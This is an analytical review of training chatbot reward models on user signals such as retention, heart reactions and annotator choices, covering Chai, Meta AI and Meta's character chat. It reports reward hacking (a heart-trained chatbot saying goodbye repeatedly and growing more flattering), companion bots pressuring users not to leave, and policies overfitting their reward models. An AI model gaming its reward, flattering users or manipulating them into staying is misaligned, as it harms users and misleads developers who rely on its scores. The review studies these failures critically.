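The policy was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The team had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Each reward model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the policy's size. The app chose each reply by best-of-N sampling with N = 4.

Three groups of new users each got a different reward model for thirty days, while a fourth group got GPT-J's replies without selection. Retention is the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day. The figures below are changes relative to the fourth group.

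| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 100 in every 1,000 new users came back on day 30 without a reward model, about 112 would come back with the continuation model, 125 with the retry model and 130 with the joint model. These increases of 12%, 25% and 30% each have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the retry model's lead over the continuation model is probably real, but the joint model's lead over the retry model could be due to chance. The joint model's clearer advantage is that it produced much longer conversations with little or no loss of retention.

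The gains in retention grew with the logarithm of time, increasing as much between days 1 and 5 as between days 5 and 25. Irvine and colleagues infer that users drop out exponentially, but two exponential declines at different rates would diverge faster than that. Their paper has a placeholder "X" for the size of the training set in these later experiments, so it is unclear how much data the three models had or whether more data would change their ranking.

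### Why longer conversations did not bring the most users back

As expected, the model trained to predict continuation made conversations longer. Its weaker effect on retention is harder to explain. The retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the retry model giving users fewer bad replies.

A more likely reason is that some replies get a user to send another message without making the app more worth returning to. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a polite farewell, and 3.60 when the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Curiosity explained much of the increase, but the researchers detected no contribution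 from enjoyment. In another experiment, similar tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

The continuation label would be 1 for a reply that keeps a departing user for two more messages, whatever the user thought of it. De Freitas and colleagues also tested real apps and found that Chai's bots responded to 13.5% of goodbyes with emotional pressure, compared with 26.5% to 59% for four other popular companion apps. They did not trace the behaviour to any reward model, and Chai's low figure is a reason not to assume its continuation model had learned to do this.

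Irvine and colleagues averaged length over every conversation in the thirty days, which may also have widened the contrast. A reward model that keeps lukewarm users in the app also adds their short conversations to the average, so better retention can make conversations look shorter.

The average also leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The team set the cutoff because a few very long conversations can swing the average. As a result, a conversation that grows from 95 messages to 105 drops out and lowers the average, and the measure does not cover the heaviest users, for whom dependence matters most.

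Chai Research calls retention its main goal but uses conversation length as a stand-in, because retention takes a month to measure and a bad chatbot drives people away in the meantime. The team normally ran the thirty-day retention test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, the retry model would have failed the screening against the continuation model, even though it brought back more users.

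### Stars, more data and a second chatbot

Star ratings worked poorly for training reward models, although they seem like the most direct evidence of what users think, since users give them, like heart reactions, to express an opinion. Of the ratings Chai collected, 84.3% were the maximum four stars and only 1.6% were one star. A reward model trained to predict four stars raised conversation length by 1.2%, within its margin of error of 2.5 points. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars raised it by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively.

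The lopsided ratings don't fully explain this. The two-star threshold is even more lopsided, with 98.4% of rated replies on one side, and it still beat the four-star threshold. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. Whether a user gives three stars or four may also depend on how generous that user is, which doesn't help choose among four replies to the same user. The team reports no retention figures for the star models, so the comparison is based on length alone.

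More data helped more than a larger reward model. Across training sets of 62,000 to 24 million replies, each tenfold increase in data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. A tenfold increase in the reward model's size added 5.0 points, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than one half its size. Stiennon and colleagues had found the reverse with summaries, where doubling the model improved accuracy more than doubling the comparisons. The two studies measured different things, and their labels also differed. Chai could collect extra labels at almost no cost, but these recorded whether a user stopped replying and were probably noisier than the labels Stiennon and colleagues got from paid annotators.

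With 24 million replies, the gain in conversation length reached about 50%, of which about 14 percentage points came from showing the reward model more of the conversation. The paper's abstract gives the gain as "up to 70%", but no result in the paper matches that figure.

Giving the reward model more replies to choose from also helped. Going from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going to sixteen by 13.6%, though the margin of error for sixteen is again given only as "X". But more candidates can mean a longer wait. When the team delayed replies by two seconds, conversations became 6.1% shorter, which would cancel most of the gain from doubling the candidates, and the team stayed with four.

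A reward model is more useful if it still works when the company changes its chatbot. Irvine and colleagues tested theirs on Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned differently. When neither chatbot used the reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16.4% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot. Adding the reward model to Pygmalion made its conversations 54.3% longer than those of Chai's chatbot alone, and 33% longer than those of Pygmalion alone. The reward model lengthened the conversations of Chai's chatbot by 36.9%, so nearly all of the benefit carried over to Pygmalion.

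This is good evidence that a reward model can transfer between policies within one product. The users, the characters and the purpose of the conversation stayed the same, and both chatbots came from the same base model. Chai Research says it sampled its training signals from several of the models it had served, which would make a reward model less dependent on one chatbot's style. The test measured only length, and it provides little evidence about whether the reward model would work in another company's app.

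### Whether more use is good for users

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. That is reasonable, but people who talk longer or come back more often aren't necessarily better off.

Some research supports the optimistic view. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion bot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* reports that, among 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, those who found their companion attentive and non-judgmental felt less lonely. But the Durham researchers recommend companions as temporary support, such as after a move, because some users may come to prefer them to people.

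Longer trials have mostly found no benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat daily with the companion app Replika or to play word games. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. They also did not find the addiction that critics fear. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

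Chatbots did less well in a comparison with human company. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports an experiment in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely.

Studies of people's ordinary use cover longer periods but can't easily separate cause from effect. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. A broader measure of social connection showed no such effect, though people who felt less connected later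 used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

Why people use a chatbot may matter as much as how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app much like Chai. More intensive users reported higher well-being, but people who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and this second link was stronger among intensive users. The measure of intensity included how proud people were of using the app, so it captured more than time spent. The positive link between intensity and well-being also disappeared in the smaller group who shared their chat logs.

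*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use, companionship or personal disclosure had lower well-being, chiefly because they spent less time with other people. This effect was small, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced time with others for each standard deviation of chatbot engagement. The team measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people with less company may instead have turned to the app more. The result still led the team to question engagement as a design goal.

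The best evidence on how people's feelings about a companion change comes from a randomised trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better.

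Reward models usually learn from reactions in the first moments after a reply, when warmth is most appealing. Chai's retry and continuation labels record such reactions. Retention covers a longer period, but it measures only whether people came back. Kirk and colleagues found that 45% of their participants grew both fonder of the AI and sadder to part from it, while 23% grew sadder to part from it but liked it less. A day-30 retention figure would count people from both groups as successes if they returned to the app that day.

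## Predicting heart reactions in Meta AI

Meta AI is Meta's chatbot for the general public. People ask it for facts, recommendations and help with writing, and some talk to it for company. Users can press and hold a reply they like to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Meta used the model to forecast how people would react to new versions of the chatbot, and then to train the chatbot itself.

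Meta already had reward models that predicted annotators' preferences. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' choices can't represent the varied goals and values of the people who use the product. The team kept the annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety and added heart reactions as a third measure. They describe hearts as a practical stand-in for user satisfaction.

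### Choosing hearts over thumbs

Meta AI also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on the first day. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower.

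These differences are modest. If 30% of new users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. Ten percentage points is also a big step, the gap between a user who gives no hearts and one who hearts every tenth reply. Thumbs down predicted retention almost as well as hearts did, so the case for hearts over thumbs down rests more on the team's impression that hearts went to warm, encouraging replies.

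People who enjoy the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so a chatbot that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users. Meta later ran an A/B test that could have checked this, but Han and colleagues report no retention figures from it.

### Learning from one heart in a thousand

About 0.1% of replies get a heart. A random sample of a million replies would contain about 1,000 with hearts, so the team raised the share to 10%, giving 100,000 replies with hearts and 900,000 without. Each example included up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, and the reply. The reward model, P[Love], was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 with a numerical head, trained with the yes/no loss described earlier.

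Adding hearts to the data multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so a prediction of 10% corresponds to a real rate of about 0.1%. The order of the replies doesn't change.

The label for replies without a heart is also unreliable, because most people who like a reply don't react to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies the lack of definite negative examples as a general problem with implicit feedback and proposes a correction. Han and colleagues simply labelled every reply without a heart as 0.

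In a test on 5,000 conversations that took place after the training data ended, P[Love] compared pairs of replies, one with a heart and one without, and scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, so P[Love] may partly have been recognising topics that attract hearts, which is the usual weakness of yes/no labels.

The team tested whether such labels can still teach a model to choose between two replies to the same message. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, randomly discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the remaining one as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at ordering pairs than one trained on the full pairs. Hearts are a harder case because the topic and mood of a Meta AI conversation are strong clues to the label. The prompts in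 the public dataset gave no such clue, since each was equally likely to keep its accepted or its rejected reply.

### Forecasting A/B tests

Han and colleagues then checked P[Love] against ten past versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get heart reactions. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared its average P[Love] score with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

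A model whose scores for single replies are uncertain can still forecast averages well, because much of the error cancels out over 10,000 replies. Ten versions is a small sample, though. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta also removed the numbers from the published graph, so readers can't see how large the forecasting errors were.

The result is good evidence that P[Love] can forecast hearts in Meta AI, but not that higher-scoring versions are better in other ways. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, and filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped. A version that made more false statements in a warmer tone could be forecast to get more hearts, and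 could in fact get them. The team therefore recommends using P[Love] to block bad releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

A later and stricter test at Meta found that a classifier with a decent record can fail on new comparisons. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether someone would return to an assistant within six hours. It predicted a change in the wrong direction in 8 of 286 comparisons from earlier A/B tests, but in 31 of 113 from later tests. All 31 errors occurred when the two models belonged to different capability tiers.

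The team had already built a second forecast that combined the classifier's score with three other facts, including which model belonged to the higher tier. It never predicted the wrong direction on the later tests. But when both models were in the same tier, its small advantage over the classifier alone could have been due to chance. Han and colleagues don't say how much their ten versions differed in capability, so the 0.95 may not hold for a very different model. Li and colleagues warn that "Engagement is not user welfare", and they use their forecasts to decide which candidates to test on users, never to approve a launch.

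Forecasts can be much weaker in other products. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline measures with A/B tests for 20 candidate models for a coding assistant. The rank correlation between predicted rejections and users' dismissals was 0.38 in one group of models and 0.62 in another. The developers concluded that they had no validated way to rank models offline.

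Fixed prompts also leave out how people adapt to a new model. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example of two models that handle easy requests equally well, but one is much better at hard requests. The better model succeeds less often in a live test, 81% against 87%, because its excellent early answers encourage people to ask for harder things. With hearts, the bias could go the other way. A warmer chatbot might attract more friendly chat, which earns more hearts, and a fixed set of prompts would miss that gain.

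### Training the chatbot to earn hearts

Meta next trained a 70-billion-parameter policy using P[Love] and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and Meta used its scores to select the best of four replies to each prompt. The policy learned to imitate the selected replies, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. Meta fixed the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied only the weight for P[Love]. It then tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts each.

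| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. The published 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller. They were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one user can leave many hearts. The correct intervals are probably wider, so the smaller gain might be due to chance.

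P[Love]'s average scores rose by 18% and 33%, in both cases more than the rate of heart reactions did, though the differences were within the published margins. Over-optimization would produce a gap in this direction, since the policy had learned to raise the score.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from preference pairs, so its zero point is arbitrary. The differences in score are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25, as between the first and last versions, means the model predicts that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. A gap of 0.07 corresponds to 52%.

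### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerful replies, with more exclamation marks, but the length hardly changed. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, especially when the user had typed gibberish. In one conversation, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

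This is reward hacking, and it came from how people use hearts. Users often give one at the end of a conversation that went well, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The heart may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the label applies only to the last reply. P[Love] learned to score farewells highly, so the policy learned to write them. Chai's conversation-length label has the opposite flaw, because it marks the last replies as bad.

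The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as the natural ones did, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, which rose 28% overall. Farewells without the word "bye" could explain some of the rest, but the warmer tone probably explains more. The goodbyes attracted attention because they were easy to spot. More flattery would have been harder to separate from the friendliness the team wanted.

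### Which conversations earn hearts

Han and colleagues sorted the conversations in the A/B test by purpose. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. These were also among the uses where hearts were most common in the training data.

Heart reactions therefore reflect some uses of the chatbot more than others. Someone who has just had a comforting conversation may well add a heart, while someone who has checked a fact usually closes the app. Suppose companionship makes up a tenth of the messages but receives half of the hearts. A 56% increase in hearts for companionship would then raise the overall rate by 28%, even if hearts for other uses stayed the same. A decline in the quality of factual answers might hardly affect the overall rate.

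P[Love] could still help in choosing between two replies to a lonely user. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a new version is better for everyone, because its average depends on how readily people give hearts in each kind of conversation.

### Weights and thresholds

Developers often combine several reward models by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

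In Meta's slightly different method, each reward model scored replies to its own prompts, and the weight determined how much each part of the training counted. The helpfulness model never scored replies to the prompts for hearts, so only the drift penalty discouraged an unhelpful farewell there.

Han and colleagues suggest a different rule for future work, which is to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high:

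reward = hearts score if helpfulness ≥ t, otherwise 0.

They expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is leaving and reject one in the middle of a conversation. They didn't test this, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested similar rules on mathematics in *GDPO*. They rewarded a language model for correct answers and for keeping answers under a length limit. Staying under the limit was the easier task, and halving the weight of its reward made little difference to the results. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

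The failure can be much worse. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded for both correctness and brevity learned to give short wrong guesses. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed this but didn't prevent it. With four attempts at each problem, one model solved 22% of the problems when trained on the sum of the two rewards, and 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers.

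Helpfulness is harder to use as a threshold than correctness. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but a helpfulness score is a prediction, and its zero point can differ between prompts. A fixed threshold could therefore be easy to pass on one prompt and impossible on another. Comparing each reply with the others for the same prompt would avoid this, for example by requiring it to score above their average.

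If two replies both pass even a well-chosen threshold, the warmer one can still win although it is less helpful. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when training models on writing tasks, where secondary rewards increasingly favoured replies that did worse on the main reward. Removing the secondary rewards raised mathematics scores by 7.9 points but lowered writing scores by 5.3. The team got better average results by adjusting the secondary scores so that they could never favour a reply with a lower main score.

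Another option is to predict many reactions instead of one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Its model makes 39 predictions about what a user will do, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or return another day. Some of them cover the same behaviour over different periods. In simulated conversations, choosing replies that made users agree raised predicted retention almost as much as choosing replies by a weighted mix of 26 of these predictions. But it also led users to write shorter messages, which the team took as a sign that users were confiding less. The weighted mix largely avoided this.

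In a live test with about 6,700 users per group, a policy trained on the mix raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 points. The team chose the weights by hand and tested only this mix on real users, so the comparison with single signals comes only from simulation.

### Learning from what users write next

People give far more feedback in their next messages than through heart reactions. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of user messages, people tried again and explained what they wanted changed, which a missing heart can't show. Only 1.25% of messages contained praise.

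Jin and colleagues had a language model revise its reply using the user's comment, then treated the revision and the original as a preference pair. Training on all the pairs raised the win rate by only 2.5 percentage points. When they filtered out poor examples with existing reward models, the gain was 23.4 points. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also found such feedback noisy. Using the content of the feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

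Reward models can learn from these messages too. *WildReward* (2026) describes models trained on users' follow-ups instead of annotators' preference pairs. These models matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests and were particularly good at recognising correct answers, one of P[Love]'s weaknesses. The developers suggest this is because people complain about long answers that are wrong.

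*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a language model without a separate reward model. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and repeats the instruction, the method gives the model that second message and checks which words of its original reply become less likely. Training then makes the model less likely to write those words. This depends on the next message being about the last reply, but in Jin and colleagues' data, about 40% of user messages were new requests instead.

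## Fifteen versions of character chat at Meta

Meta lets people create chatbot characters, each with a name, traits and instructions, and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The product is meant for entertainment and companionship, not for looking up facts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Meta developed fifteen versions of the language model behind the characters. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight over the following eight months. The team kept retraining its reward models and testing them on new data, so the paper is a rare record of how a reward model's accuracy changes over time.

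### The development cycle

Meta built each version after the launch in much the same way. It took a sample of recent conversations, removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, and thinned out near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample. Annotators compared pairs of replies, and the team trained reward models on their choices. The team then fine-tuned the policy, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to imitate the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. In a seven-day A/B test, about 10% of users got the new version and another 10% kept the current one.

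The team judged each test by two measures. Engagement breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters during the week. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them. Depth can fall even when total use rises. If 100 people send 20 messages each and a new version attracts 20 more people who send 5 each, the total grows by 5% but depth drops from 20 to 17.5.

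### Why annotators' choices came first

Meta trained models to predict five of its many user signals: whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down or write feedback. It still used annotators' comparisons as the main reward and user signals as an auxiliary one. Nie and colleagues found that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control what went into the annotators' data. For example, they filtered pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from just learning to prefer long replies or emojis. They could not do the same with a thumbs up, because the user saw only one reply.

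Annotators' labels are noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the team tested reward models before and after training on these judgements. Accuracy against one randomly chosen annotator's label stayed close to 59%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%. Training only on the unanimous pairs gave no clear advantage over training on one random label per pair. Disagreement among annotators therefore obscured the improvement during evaluation more than it interfered with training.

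The annotators were also guessing what other people would find engaging, and only the A/B test at the end of the cycle could show whether they were right.

### Accuracy on later data

In static annotation, annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible final replies. In live annotation, they chatted with a character and chose between two replies at each turn. The table shows how often four successive reward models picked the reply that annotators preferred. Each model learned from all comparisons up to and including the month in its row. Each cell gives the percentage for static conversations, then the percentage for live chats.

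| Latest training data | Tested on September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September model picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of static pairs from its own month, but in 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three months. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

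Part of this drop may come from testing the models on some of the same pairs they were trained on. Nie and colleagues say they kept the conversations used for win rates separate from the training data, but they don't say so for this table. Any overlap would inflate a model's accuracy for its own month. It wouldn't affect the low figures for later months, which matter more because a company uses its reward model on conversations that take place after the model is trained.

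### Why accuracy fell

The September model probably did worse on later data because each batch contained kinds of comparison that the earlier ones lacked, rather than because people's tastes changed. Gradual changes in taste would have made the model a little worse each month, but it lost about 15 points on static pairs within a month and then stayed level, doing as well on December's data as on October's. Later models also did well on both old and new batches, which would be difficult if people's preferences had reversed.

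New features are one possible reason the reward models did badly on the following month's data. In September 2024, version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, and at the end of the month version 10 let characters send pictures unprompted. A reward model trained on September's data would have had few or no examples of unprompted pictures. But the model trained on October's data did just as badly on November's, and Nie and colleagues report no comparable launch in between.

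The policy changed with every release, so each batch also contained replies in a new style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to this kind of distribution shift. It proposes retraining the reward model periodically during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy would be likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

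People's preferences also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied participants who answered moral questions over several sessions. For those whose preferences shifted, models trained on their earlier answers got worse over time in three of four settings. At Meta, annotators supplied the labels, so changes among users would affect the data mainly through the conversations they started.

The table can't separate these causes, but retraining helped. Adding December's comparisons raised accuracy on that month's static pairs from 61.9% to 74.2%, and on its live chats from 54.6% to 66.9%, while accuracy on earlier months never fell by more than a point. The team credits this to keeping its annotation guidelines nearly constant. Recent data also helped in an A/B test of two copies of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest version and the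 other on conversations from earlier versions. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher for the copy trained on recent conversations.

### Version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases. But in the A/B test, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Given that margin, the loss may have been tiny, but the previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

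A second reward model, trained on internal traffic from contractors, researchers and content specialists trying out the characters, had by contrast given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the user-traffic model by shifting towards replies that this model couldn't score reliably. A pairwise reward model, also listed under user traffic, gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%, so changing the model's format did little to expose the error.

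An outdated reward model can't fully explain why version 12 did worse than version 11. The release dates suggest that the October reward model guided version 11 and the November one guided version 12. On live chats from the following month, the October model scored 51.0% and the November model 54.6%, yet version 11 succeeded. The team blames aggressive optimization for the difference.

The team also blames heavy use of emojis, but the paper's own figures show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. Such habits also need not come from the reward model. When the team removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

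### A ceiling on the win rate

After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. It also began to treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning.

| Version | Win rate, user-traffic model | Win rate, internal model | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
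| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the 65% limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% under the user-traffic model. Strictly enforcing that limit would have blocked versions 11 and 14, two of the three most successful releases. Elsewhere the team gives the limit as 70%, which fits the table better, but only because it separates version 12 from all the others. A large gap between the two reward models' win rates is a more convincing warning sign, since the gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. However, both rules are based on a single failure, version 12.

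Across the eight releases, the change in depth has a correlation of about 0.1 with the user-traffic win rate and about 0.5 with the internal model's win rate. With only eight releases, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Meta's heart predictor had reached a correlation of 0.95, but the chatbots in that test had not been trained to earn hearts. Here, each policy had been trained to raise reward-model scores, and the reward models kept changing.

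The reward model's scores showed signs of inflation before the launch too. In versions 2 to 7, the model scored the new version above the old one 56% of the time on average, while people preferred the new version only 51% of the time. Some over-optimization could explain this gap, but so could careless or inconsistent human judgements, which pull any win rate towards 50%.

### Research on over-optimization since 2022

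Version 12 resembles the falling part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, when they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

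R = d(α − β ln d),

where d again measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a company collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model along the way. With k equal rounds, the formula becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gold score peaks where its slope, α − β ln d + β ln k − β, equals zero, which gives d = k × e^(α/β − 1). The score there is βd. Three rounds should therefore take the policy three times as far as one round before quality falls, and produce three times the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that improvement never gets harder.

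*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training, using small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover.

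Meta's cycle is close to that approach. The team adds new comparisons to the old ones and starts its training from Llama 3.1. This may help explain why version 13 did so well after version 12's failure. Version 13's depth was 19.4% higher, and recovering version 12's loss would account for only about three points of that.

How far a policy can safely drift also depends on how relevant the comparisons are. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the safe drift grows with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If p falls to a tenth of its value, the safe drift shrinks by ln 10, or about 2.3, which in best-of-N sampling means choosing from roughly a tenth as many candidates.

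Quality doesn't always fall after its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and found that the gold score levelled off while the reward model's score kept rising. They put both scores on the same scale and calculated the share of the apparent gain that was not real:

unsupported share = 1 − (rise in gold score / rise in reward-model score).

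It was between 41% and 66%. They credit the penalty for drift with preventing a collapse. An A/B test of such a policy might show a smaller benefit than the reward model had predicted, but no harm.

They also compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both were trained on the same pool of comparisons, and both were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. Policies trained with the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. Those trained with the Llama model did so in at most 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore lead to policies with opposite faults, and accuracy alone won't show which faults to expect.

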